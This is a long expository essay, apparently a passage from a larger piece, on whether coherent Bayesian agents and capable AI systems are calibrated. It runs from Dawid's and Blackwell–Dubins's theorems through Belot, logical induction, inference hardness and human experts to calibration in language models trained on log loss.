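Dawid also proved that coherent forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. Suppose a forecaster gives a chance of rain for tomorrow, learns whether it rained, updates and forecasts again. Someone else picks a set of days to check, using any rule that depends only on what the forecaster knew before each day's weather, such as picking days when the forecast was close to 30% or days that followed a wet day. The forecaster must be certain that, if the set is infinite, the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero as more of them are counted.

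A coherent forecaster expects its errors to cancel out. When it says 30%, it sees a 30% chance that the outcome will be 0.7 above the forecast and a 70% chance that it will be 0.3 below, so its expected error is zero. This holds every day, whatever has happened before, so no rule based on past information can pick out days on which the forecaster expects to be too high or too low.

All the probabilities in this theorem are the forecaster's own. The agent that is certain of the biased coin satisfies the theorem because it is certain that 90% of the tosses will land heads in the long run. If it sees exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, a result it gave a probability of about 5 in a trillion trillion, it has to attribute this to chance and still forecast 90% for the next toss.

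Dawid imagines a forecaster who each day names a temperature that tomorrow's maximum in Denver is equally likely to fall above or below. If the maximum turned out higher on 80% of days, most people would start naming higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster has already taken their record into account in choosing each temperature, so a further correction would mean giving two different probabilities to one event on the same information. Dawid concludes that forecasters who recalibrate in this way are incoherent, but he thinks they should do it anyway and treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program. He says that his confidence in coherence as a universal standard is shaken.

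The statistician Joseph Kadane replied in a comment published with Dawid's paper that coherence is a very mild requirement, and that a complete prior already specifies how to respond to every possible record. On this view, a forecaster who wants to raise the temperatures after a bad run should have started with a prior that raises them in that case. Kadane admits that nobody could write down a complete prior, because it would have to anticipate all future data and discoveries.

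Dawid's theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a forecaster without this feedback that regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if it also regards them as independent. Suppose a historian gives a 70% probability to each of 100 claims that all depend on whether one document is genuine. The historian knows that either all the claims are true or none are, and so is certain to be miscalibrated on them despite being coherent. With feedback, the historian could learn whether the first claim was true and then get the other 99 right.

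### When an agent's forecasts converge on the truth

Some theorems do guarantee success in the world. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best known one in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states it for two probability distributions over an endless stream of observations. Let $P$ be the agent's distribution and $Q$ the true one. The theorem requires that every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$, so that the agent has not ruled out anything that might really happen. If this holds, then as both distributions are updated on the same observations, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. This happens with probability 1 under the true distribution, not just under the agent's own.

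The condition excludes even some agents whose forecasts converge on the right probability. The agent that is certain of the biased coin fails it, because it rules out a long-run frequency of 50%, which a fair coin is certain to produce. The agent that gave the fair coin a 0.1% chance meets it. The agent with the uniform prior fails, because it spreads its probability over a continuous range and so gives zero probability to a frequency of exactly 50%. Its forecasts for the next toss still converge on 50%, but it will never believe that the long-run frequency is exactly 50%.

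The agent with the uniform prior needs only a weaker condition to learn the coin's bias. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, recounts David Freedman's 1963 proof that, in independent trials with a finite number of possible outcomes, an agent will converge on the true chances if its prior gives some probability to every range around them, however narrow. With infinitely many possible outcomes, this condition is not enough. Freedman found priors that meet it but lead an agent, on ordinary data, to become ever more confident of the wrong chances.

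### Belot's objection

Belot argues that theorems like these are an embarrassment for Bayesians because they imply that agents must be arrogant. Suppose an agent sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole string is periodic, meaning it repeats the same block forever. Any finite stretch is compatible with either answer. Belot calls the agent open-minded if further digits could always move its probability of "periodic" to the other side of 50%.

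An opponent who chooses the digits of an infinite string can keep an open-minded agent from ever settling on whether the string is periodic. The opponent shows digits from a periodic string until the agent thinks "periodic" is more likely than not, switches to digits from a string that never settles into repetition until the agent changes its mind, and then repeats the process. An agent that isn't open-minded will at some point settle on an answer for good, even though that answer is wrong for some of the strings it could still be seeing. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many strings.

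Belot objects that a Bayesian agent must give probability zero to the whole set of strings on which it fails. He doesn't blame Bayesians for failing, and other methods also fail on this problem. But a sensible person might choose a method while admitting some chance that it will never find the answer, and a Bayesian isn't allowed to admit this.

Belot extends this to calibration. Every Bayesian who forecasts snow is certain that their average error will approach zero, both on days when they give snow at least a 50% chance and on days when they give it less. Yet every such forecaster fails this test on what Belot calls typical sequences of weather. "Typical" is a topological term here and doesn't mean frequent. If a fair coin generated the weather, a typical set of sequences could have probability zero. The result therefore shows that Bayesians cannot express a reasonable doubt about their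 own calibration, but not that they will often be miscalibrated.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the objection does not apply to Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian can doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the priors Elga and others propose to allow this kind of modesty also allow an agent to converge to certainty in something false.

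### Calibration whatever happens

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, and Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none can. An opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's rule could make the real chance of rain 50 points higher than the forecast whenever the forecast is 50% or less, and $1-x$ whenever the forecast $x$ is above 50%. It would then rain on about 70% of the days with a 20% forecast and about 10% of the days with a 90% forecast.

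This works against any forecaster whose rule and the past determine its next forecast, including a Bayesian with a fixed prior. But the opponent has to know the forecast before choosing the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who can randomise can defeat this opponent, bringing its probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence.

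Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that some randomised forecasting strategy is nearly calibrated against every sequence of outcomes. The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent that chooses the weather, and the forecaster's loss is its miscalibration. If the opponent has to announce its strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster can work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest percentage point, say, and end up very nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster that can randomise can do just as well without the announcement.

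Randomising helps because it hides the next forecast. Suppose the opponent tries to make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The opponent can't do this if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51% after the opponent has fixed the weather. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that the opponent in these results can see everything the forecaster does except its random choices. They also prove that, in general, the error of randomised strategies can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so reducing it to a tenth can take a hundred times as many forecasts.

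The forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology for any of this. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that calibration cannot identify an expert. Checking more subsets of days can expose some ignorant forecasters. If it rains every other day, for instance, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days but not over the odd-numbered ones. But Foster and Vohra report that a randomising forecaster can pass every such check that a computer program could carry out. To do so in this example, it would eventually have to forecast nearly 100% on wet days and nearly 0% on dry ones, so it would have learned something about the weather. Even so, the guarantee is only that its past forecasts will eventually match past outcomes, with no time limit and no assurance that future forecasts will be good.

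Foster and Hart also show that forecaster B's scale can be corrected while the record is still growing, by replacing each new forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the amount the forecaster was losing through miscalibration, whatever the weather does. For the agent that always says 90% about a fair coin, the corrected forecasts settle near 50% and the score improves from 0.41 to 0.25. Dawid showed that a coherent forecaster cannot make this kind of correction to its own forecasts. Someone else can make it and remain coherent, because they need not share the forecaster's prior.

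### Logical induction

Real agents also have to be uncertain about mathematics, where strict coherence requires certainty about every theorem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner that meets a weaker standard. Its probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 80 cents means a probability of 80%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems one by one. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

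The logical induction criterion relaxes the Dutch book condition. A logical inductor may be incoherent for a long time, as long as no efficient trader can make unbounded profits from it, and its probabilities become coherent only in the limit. Unlike a standard Bayesian, it can change its probability for a sentence just by computing for longer.

Ruling out these traders also produces a form of calibration. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing sentences at 80 cents and only 60% of them were true. A trader could sell shares in them and make an average of 20 cents on each, forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the fraction of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents approaches a limit, that limit is near 80%. Unlike Dawid's theorem, which concerns what a forecaster expects, this result concerns which sentences are actually true.

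The frequency doesn't always settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group is assigned its own very distant digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. If nobody can predict these digits, 50% is the right probability for each sentence. But every group is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the overall frequency of truth keeps swinging, and a reasoner that gives exactly the right probabilities will look badly miscalibrated most of the time. In this case, the theorem guarantees only that the frequency will keep coming back to about 50%.

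Feedback gives a stronger result. If an efficient procedure can find out whether each sentence in a sequence is true before the reasoner must assign a probability to the next one, the difference between the average probability and the fraction of sentences that are true goes to zero. The same holds for any subset that meets this condition and that an efficient rule can select, even if the rule uses the reasoner's probabilities.

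Oakes's opponent doesn't refute these results, because it relies on a sharp jump at 50%. The rules here have soft edges, so a price just outside the chosen range can count partly. Foster and Hart note that if calibration is softened in a similar way, forecasters who don't randomise can achieve it on every sequence.

The theorems describe what happens eventually and give no useful limit on how long it takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. The algorithm shows that a computable reasoner can become calibrated about mathematics without being a perfect Bayesian, but not that any system people could build would do so in time to be useful.

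### What the claim about powerful agents needs

Someone who argues that a powerful Bayesian agent would be calibrated therefore has to assume, beyond coherence, that the agent's prior gives reasonable weight to something close to the truth and that the agent finds out how its forecasts turned out. Greater capability could help with both, since a more capable agent can consider more hypotheses and collect more data. But it can't always make outcomes arrive sooner. The agent that gave a fair coin one chance in a thousand changed its mind after 14 tosses, which take a minute or two. Waiting for the results of 14 presidential elections, held every four years, would take more than half a century.

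Feedback in one domain improves calibration in another only if the agent's prior connects the two. An agent could learn from thousands of failed programs that it overestimates its chances of writing working code. If its prior treats its judgement about code as unrelated to its judgement about medicine, it will remain just as overconfident about medicine while still being coherent.

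## The case that capable systems can be poorly calibrated

Some researchers doubt that more capable systems will be well calibrated. Ideal Bayesian reasoning requires more computation than any real agent has, and it may be too unlike real thinking to help explain it. An agent can also do many tasks well even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Human experts are often overconfident in their own fields.

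### Whether the ideal resembles thinking

Richard Ngo raises the first of these doubts in *Against strong bayesianism*. He disputes the view that Bayesian reasoning is an ideal that helps us understand less capable reasoners, though he doesn't object to Bayesian statistics. He begins with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that is only a giant lookup table. Suppose the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. The machine would act like an ideal superintelligence for a million years, but studying it would teach us nothing about how thinking works, because it doesn't think. Nobody could build it either, because even at one bit of input per second, the table would need more entries after five minutes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

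Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian has the same problem. To be sure of giving the truth some probability, it has to consider every way the universe could be, and the only way to list them all is to list every possible computer program. To update on an observation, it has to work out what each universe would look like up to that moment. Ngo concludes that this is simulation on an unimaginable scale rather than thinking, and that the two happen to give the same answers only when computing power is infinite.

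Ngo also imagines a literal-minded person who tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to ignore old evidence, since an ideal Bayesian has already taken it into account. She wonders how much time to spend on the hypothesis that an evil demon is deceiving her. She plans to stop testing her ideas by making predictions, because an ideal Bayesian learns just as much by checking a hypothesis against results it already has. These are all bad ideas for people. A defender of Bayesianism can explain why, but the explanations rely on common sense about slow and biased reasoners. Ngo still thinks people should express beliefs as probabilities and judge them with a proper scoring rule, but he doesn't think this advice depends on the concept of an ideal reasoner.

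The usual reply is Yudkowsky's comparison with the Carnot engine, which is a limit rather than a design. A commenter below Ngo's post adds that writing equations on a car's casing won't make it more efficient, and reading about optics won't improve anyone's eyesight. But someone who understands optics can sometimes work out that a line that looks bent is straight.

Another commenter describes using the ideal this way at work. Part of a large company's spelling checker combined a prior with evidence, although nobody there remembered that it did. Its formula had two exponents, which would both be 1 under Bayes' theorem, but over the years engineers had let them drift to the different values that fitted the data best. The commenter could think of no good reason for the two to differ, looked for one, and found that some of the test data was also in the training data. The checker improved after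 the team fixed this and made the exponents equal. The exponents still weren't 1, so the ideal helped find a bug in a program that never fully followed it.

Idealised limits are useful elsewhere. Physicists learn about ordinary gases by studying infinitely many particles, and computer scientists compare programs by how their running times grow on very large inputs. However, a commenter replies that people should check whether the method works in each new field. For example, the matrix multiplication algorithms that are fastest in the limit are impractical on real computers.

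This seems right, and it leaves the Carnot comparison incomplete. An engineer can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures and then measure how far the engine falls short. Nobody can do the same for an AI system, because the best achievable score depends on which prior the system should have started with.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a 2025 post, uses the comparison between Bayesian reasoning and Carnot's engine against the people who make it. No engine can be more efficient than Carnot's, but some statistical methods are better calibrated than Bayesian ones. A Bayesian's 95% interval expresses only what the Bayesian believes, with no guarantee of how often such intervals contain the truth.

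Suppose a Bayesian program estimates the acceleration of a falling object, which is really 9.8 metres per second squared. The program's prior is a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Even if the program updates without mistakes, its 95% intervals would contain the true value about 2% of the time after 20 measurements, 53% after 100 and 91% after 1,000.

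The post recommends conformal prediction instead, which needs no prior. Suppose a program has predicted the temperature on 99 days, and the order of the days makes no difference. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest past error. An interval that extends that far on either side of tomorrow's prediction will contain the true temperature 95% of the time, however the program made the prediction.

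This guarantee holds only on average over all days, so the intervals could be too narrow every winter and too wide every summer. It fails if the climate changes. If the program predicts badly, the intervals will be too wide to be much use.

A commenter objects that a prior containing everything the forecaster knew would not be so far from the truth. The post's author replies that there is no reason to assume this, and that doing so gets the reasoning backwards. The author is right that coherence gives no reason to assume it. But a powerful AI system could use conformal prediction too. The example therefore suggests that calibration is a technique a system might or might not have, rather than a result of being a good Bayesian.

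Ngo (2024) later argued in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* that Bayesian reasoning covers only a special case, in which somebody has already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true. Measuring evidence in bits, each of which halves the possibilities, works well for guessing a stranger's name. But if everyone with a PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit towards unifying quantum mechanics and general relativity, physicists would have finished many times over. They haven't, because most of the work is constructing a theory that could be true at all.

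*Why I'm not a Bayesian* also rejects the idea that every claim is simply true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which would mean there are no mountains. Ngo would rather judge whole models by how close they are to the truth, although he admits that nobody has a good definition of closeness.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that degrees of truth don't help. If someone claims that a shop is 500 metres away, it is more useful to ask how many metres off the claim might be. Vague words have several meanings, and people use context to pick one. A Bayesian can represent this inside a larger model, but Wentworth agrees that Bayesianism gives almost no guidance on how to build such models.

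If scientific ability is mostly the ability to construct good models, a system could become much better at science without becoming any better at judging how likely its models are to be right. It would also have to decide how much probability to leave for explanations it hasn't thought of, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine that amount.

### What updating costs

An agent could fully accept the Bayesian ideal and still be unable to calculate its own posteriors. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion entries. Researchers avoid such tables by using Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables directly influence which others. Each variable then needs only a small table. If at most three others directly influence each variable, 240 entries are enough for all 30.

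Bayesian networks make probabilities easy to store, but using them can still be hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. A method that always did this quickly could also be used to solve a huge family of difficult problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

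Cooper's proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network. The puzzle is whether any choice of true and false for the letters in a formula, such as "(x or y) and (not-x or z)", makes the formula true. In the network, a fair coin decides each letter, and a light turns on only when the formula is true. The probability that the light is on equals the share of choices that solve the puzzle, which is 4 out of 8 here. Anyone who could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, even one with thousands of letters, by checking whether the probability is above zero.

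Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate answers are no easier to compute in general. *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter, notes that the problem remains NP-hard even if the estimate is allowed to be off by almost 0.5. An agent that always answers 50% is never off by more than 0.5, so no fast method can guarantee much better accuracy than that agent in the worst case.

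Simulating the network many times and counting the results can fail to give even a rough estimate when the evidence is rare. Suppose a puzzle has 50 letters, each set by a coin flip, and an alarm sounds if the flips happen to solve the puzzle or if 60 extra coins all land heads. If the alarm sounds and the puzzle has no solution, the extra coins must all have landed heads. If the puzzle has at least one solution, the chance that they did is less than one in a thousand. Even a very rough estimate of that chance would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution. But if there is exactly one solution, the alarm sounds only about once in a million billion simulations, so simulating and counting would take far too long.

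These results are about the worst case, and many networks are easier. Dagum and Luby later found a fast method that works as long as no variable depends too sharply on the others. Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from relationships that are nearly deterministic, like the one between the light and the alarm. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) states that exact calculation is also feasible when each variable has few possible values and the connections are not too tangled.

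An agent can't choose to face only easy networks, though. The 1993 result means that no general guarantee supports the common claim that real minds approximate Bayesian updating. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?*, goes further and argues that it is a mistake to view the human mind as approximating Bayesian updating, on any reasonable understanding of approximation.

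The hardness results limit an agent's resolution and coherence, but they don't force it to be miscalibrated. If half of a thousand logic puzzles have solutions and an agent can't tell which ones, it can say 50% for each and be perfectly calibrated. Its estimates would have no resolution, and they would be incoherent because logic already settles whether each puzzle has a solution. The agent becomes miscalibrated only if it doesn't know how often its shortcuts fail.

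*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a problem for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. But most guarantees for Bayesian reasoners assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Without this assumption, an agent's probabilities may not be calibrated and may oscillate forever.

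Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 90% of the time or that it lands heads 10% of the time. It starts out thinking them equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. The agent therefore forecasts heads with 89% probability when heads are two ahead, and with 11% when tails are two ahead. With a fair coin, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent keeps moving from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other. In the long run, most of its forecasts are close to 90% or 10%, but heads comes up half the time in both groups.

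The agent's total log loss is still guaranteed never to exceed that of its better hypothesis by more than 0.69, however many tosses there are. More generally, the gap is at most the negative logarithm of the prior probability the agent gave that hypothesis. This guarantee is very useful when at least one hypothesis predicts well, but here both do badly. They average a loss of about 1.20 per toss, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%.

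The agent could add a third hypothesis or, as Dawid recommends, recalibrate its probabilities using its track record. But neither step is a Bayesian update on the original hypotheses, and *Embedded Agency* concludes that agents inside their worlds need kinds of updating that the standard framework doesn't provide. An embedded agent therefore needs something besides Bayes' theorem to be calibrated. People also disagree about whether a capable agent would check its record.

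### Tasks that do not reward calibration

The argument that optimization removes errors applies only to errors that cost the agent something. On many tasks, wrong probabilities cost nothing.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a model's real chances of being right with each are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A calibrated model assigns the answers exactly these probabilities and picks the first. An overconfident model assigns them 0.99, 0.007 and 0.003 and also picks the first. Both get half of such questions right, so a test that counts only correct answers gives them the same score, and training on that test would not push either model to change.

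Now let the models decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining scores 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. The calibrated model sees that 0.5 is too low and declines. The overconfident model expects to gain 0.96 points, answers, and loses 1 point on average.

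| Model | Confidence in its first answer | Average score if it must answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | Average score if it may decline (1, −3 or 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.5 | −1 |

Most multiple-choice exams don't require good calibration, because they don't penalize wrong answers and so reward guessing. Chess requires little calibration too. A player has to move, and needs to know which move is best but not how likely it is to win. Calibration also matters little when checking is easy and reliable. A system that writes mathematical proofs can submit a hundred attempts to a proof checker and keep one that passes, whether it expected 5 or 95 of them to work. Much programming is similar if there are good tests and failed attempts do no damage.

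Calibration matters when the right action depends on how likely something is. For example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient now or order another scan, an insurer sets a price, and a lawyer advises a client whether to settle. An AI agent about to delete files has to decide whether to ask its user first.

In investing, someone with a real advantage can still lose nearly everything by being too sure of it. Suppose two traders can bet at even odds on events that happen 60% of the time. Both use the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run. At even odds, the fraction of their money to stake is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning. The calibrated trader puts that probability at 60% and stakes 20% each time. The other puts it at 90% and stakes 80%. After six wins and four losses, the first trader has $1.22 for every dollar they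 started with, and the second has about 5 cents.

One reply to this argument is that long tasks contain many decisions like these. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of writing each of a program's 20 parts correctly. The whole program then has a 36% chance of working. If the agent thinks its chance is 99.9% for each part, it expects the program to work 98% of the time and sees little reason to test anything. As AI systems take on longer tasks, knowing when to check their work, ask for help or give up should affect how often they succeed.

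This is a good reply, but a habit can serve much the same purpose. An agent that always runs the tests will catch its mistakes even when it is sure it made none. Pilots go through the same checklist before every flight without estimating the chance that they have forgotten something. A system could therefore become very good at long tasks by learning many such habits, with little change to its stated probabilities. Habits work less well when checking takes a lot of time or money. An agent that can check only one decision in fifty needs some idea of which one is most likely to be wrong.

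Even then, it may only need to rank its decisions correctly. If a system assigns 99% confidence to a decision that has an 80% chance of being right, and 90% to one that has a 50% chance, it can still identify which to check first. It will go wrong only when it has to compare its confidence with an outside standard, such as the 0.75 in the example above.

### Human experts

Human experts can be skilled without being well calibrated, but their calibration can also be excellent, at least in weather forecasting. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler studied thousands of rain forecasts that professionals in Chicago made over four years. The frequency of rain was close to the stated probability across nearly the whole scale.

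Doctors did much worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981). They examined 1,531 patients with coughs and estimated each patient's chance of having pneumonia, and chest X-rays then showed who had it. Of the patients they gave the highest chances, between 80% and 90%, no more than about a fifth had pneumonia.

These doctors may have overstated the probability of pneumonia out of caution. Missing a case is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and a doctor who wants an X-ray may write down a number that justifies it. But caution can't explain the results of *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), in which Meyer, Payne and colleagues gave 118 doctors written cases to diagnose. The doctors got 55% of the easier cases right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average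 confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of this kind. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

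The usual explanation for these differences is feedback. Weather forecasters give a probability of rain every day and find out the next day whether it rained. A doctor may never learn what happened to a patient who went home or saw someone else. Political experts often wait years to learn the outcome, and their predictions are usually vague enough that they can claim to have been right whatever happens. The three groups differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that feedback is the cause.

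In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had volunteers give probabilities for 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, and told them after each session how well calibrated they had been. The volunteers improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. However, the training helped only modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. Calibration may therefore be quick to learn in one area but slow to spread to others, which gives some reason to doubt that general ability produces it everywhere.

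Some people make the stronger claim that the most successful people are not the best calibrated. Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new business owners. Of these, 81% put their chances of success at 7 in 10 or better, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Roughly half of new American businesses close within five years. If founders like these built the world's largest companies, overconfidence may look like part of being capable.

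Selection can explain this pattern even if overconfidence only does harm. Suppose 2,000 equally able people can each risk $1 million on a venture that has a 5% chance of paying $10 million. On average, the venture loses $500,000. Half are calibrated, so they turn it down. The other half think the chance of success is 20%, so they accept. About 50 of them end up $9 million richer, and the other 950 lose their million. The 50 richest people are now all overconfident, although the overconfident half lost an average of $500,000 each. Fame may work in a similar way if television producers prefer guests who sound sure.

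Confidence might also help directly, by winning over investors or keeping someone going after a failure. These surveys can't separate this effect from selection, so they are poor evidence that overconfidence makes anyone more capable.

The argument that capable AI systems can be poorly calibrated doesn't depend on overconfidence being useful. It depends only on capable people being overconfident, and selection doesn't explain why the doctors were, because nobody chose them after seeing whose risks had paid off. A defender of the Bayesian view can reply that evolution and medical school never optimized doctors very hard for good probabilities, and that a stronger process might do better. Whether it did would depend on what it rewarded.

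## Whether training on prediction produces calibration

Because base training uses log loss, it rewards good probabilities directly. Suppose a model gives 70% to its preferred answer on each of a large set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Its expected log loss on whether the preferred answer is right is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696.$$

If the model gave those answers 60% instead, the loss would be 0.673. It could lower its loss this way without learning anything about the questions, just by changing 70% to 60%. Training keeps adjusting a model in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it should produce a change this simple.

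### When a low loss means good calibration

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues made this argument precise in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023). They proved that, under any strictly proper score, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction based only on the forecast, such as changing every 70% to 60%, would improve its expected score. This is because such a score is best, on average, when the forecast for a group of events equals their frequency.

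They call this condition local optimality because a completely different forecaster might still do much better. Forecaster A, who says 30% every day, meets the condition.

Minimising log loss doesn't always produce calibrated forecasts, though people often assume it does. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, makes this claim about logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve to data. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample. Half the cases are negative, with readings spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with readings spread evenly from −1 to 3. A reading between −1 and 1 is equally likely to come from either group, while a reading outside that range can come from only one. The ideal forecast is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1, but a logistic curve can't make those jumps. The curve with the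 lowest log loss gives a reading of 0.9 about a 79% chance of being positive, when the true frequency is 50%. Changing that forecast to 50% would reduce the loss at that reading, but any logistic curve that did so would increase the loss by more at other readings.

Neural networks are more flexible, because a few extra layers can compute almost any smooth correction to a network's output. For smooth corrections, Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version of their result. For example, if no such correction would improve a forecaster's Brier score by more than 0.0001, a smoothed measure of its calibration error is at most 0.01. They also prove that minimising a proper loss plus a penalty for complexity gives calibrated forecasts if the family of models includes the corrected versions and the corrections add little to the penalty. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees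 Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses the same approach for a common penalty on large weights. It is plausible that ordinary training of large networks also ends up locally optimal, but nobody has proved it.

The loss also has to be low on new data, not just on the training data. In the 2010s, developers trained image classifiers until they fitted small datasets almost perfectly, and many of these classifiers were badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that the developers cared about how many images a classifier labelled correctly, so they often kept training while its log loss on new images rose. Developers of language models watch the loss on text the model hasn't seen and stop training before it rises.

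The prediction holds up well for single tokens. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, recalibrated 45 publicly available model checkpoints and measured their log loss on held-out text. Recalibration always reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. In the example above, changing 70% to 60% reduces the loss by about 3%, and a reduction of 0.34% would correspond to an error of about 3 percentage points. However, the measured reduction is an average over all the tokens in ordinary text, so it could hide larger errors on the few tokens that answer a factual question. A different kind of correction might also have reduced the loss more.

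### Early results on multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest way to connect token predictions to answers, because each answer is one token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 billion to 52 billion parameters, on a wide range of questions with lettered options. The larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. Calibration also improved when the prompt included solved examples, but it got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because even the largest model chose it too rarely.

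Kadavath and colleagues also had models write an answer and then give the probability that it was true. With some examples in the prompt, these probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. Models judged short answers better when they were shown several of their other attempts at the same question.

In another experiment, they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Each model answered every trivia question 30 times, and the share of correct answers was the target. The largest models became very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but this skill only partly transferred to other tasks. Given one arithmetic problem it usually got right and one it usually got wrong, the 52-billion-parameter model still gave the first a higher probability 93% of the time. But its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training that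 included arithmetic. So the model had kept most of its resolution but lost much of its calibration. The volunteers in the 1980 feedback experiment had a similar problem with transfer.

### From words to answers

It is less obvious why a model should be calibrated on open-ended questions. Log loss scores the words of a reply and has no term for the answer that "Paris" and "It's Paris" share. Nakkiran and colleagues, who measure confidence by sampling many replies and grouping them by meaning, offer an explanation that is part proof and part conjecture.

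They prove that this grouped confidence is calibrated exactly when a certain kind of correction can't lower the loss. The correction raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the model's top answer, by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in that answer. They then assume, as Błasiok and colleagues do, that base training already makes every improvement that is easy to learn. The remaining question is whether a model that writes one token at a time could easily learn this correction.

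Suppose 40% of a model's replies begin with "Paris", 10% begin with "Rome" and 50% begin with "The capital of France is". Of the replies with the long opening, 60% go on to say Paris and the rest say Rome, so the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. To reduce it to 60%, the model has to multiply the probability of each Paris reply by 0.64 and then rescale everything to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the probability of each opening changes by a factor of

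$$1 - 0.36g,$$

where $g$ is the share of replies with that opening that end up saying Paris. "Paris" falls from 40% to 34%, "Rome" rises to 13%, and the long opening rises slightly to 52%. Replies with the long opening must then say Paris 49% of the time instead of 60%.

To calculate any of this, the model must be able to estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up saying Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make the correction given these estimates. This shows that the correction is easy to represent, but not that the model would learn it in training.

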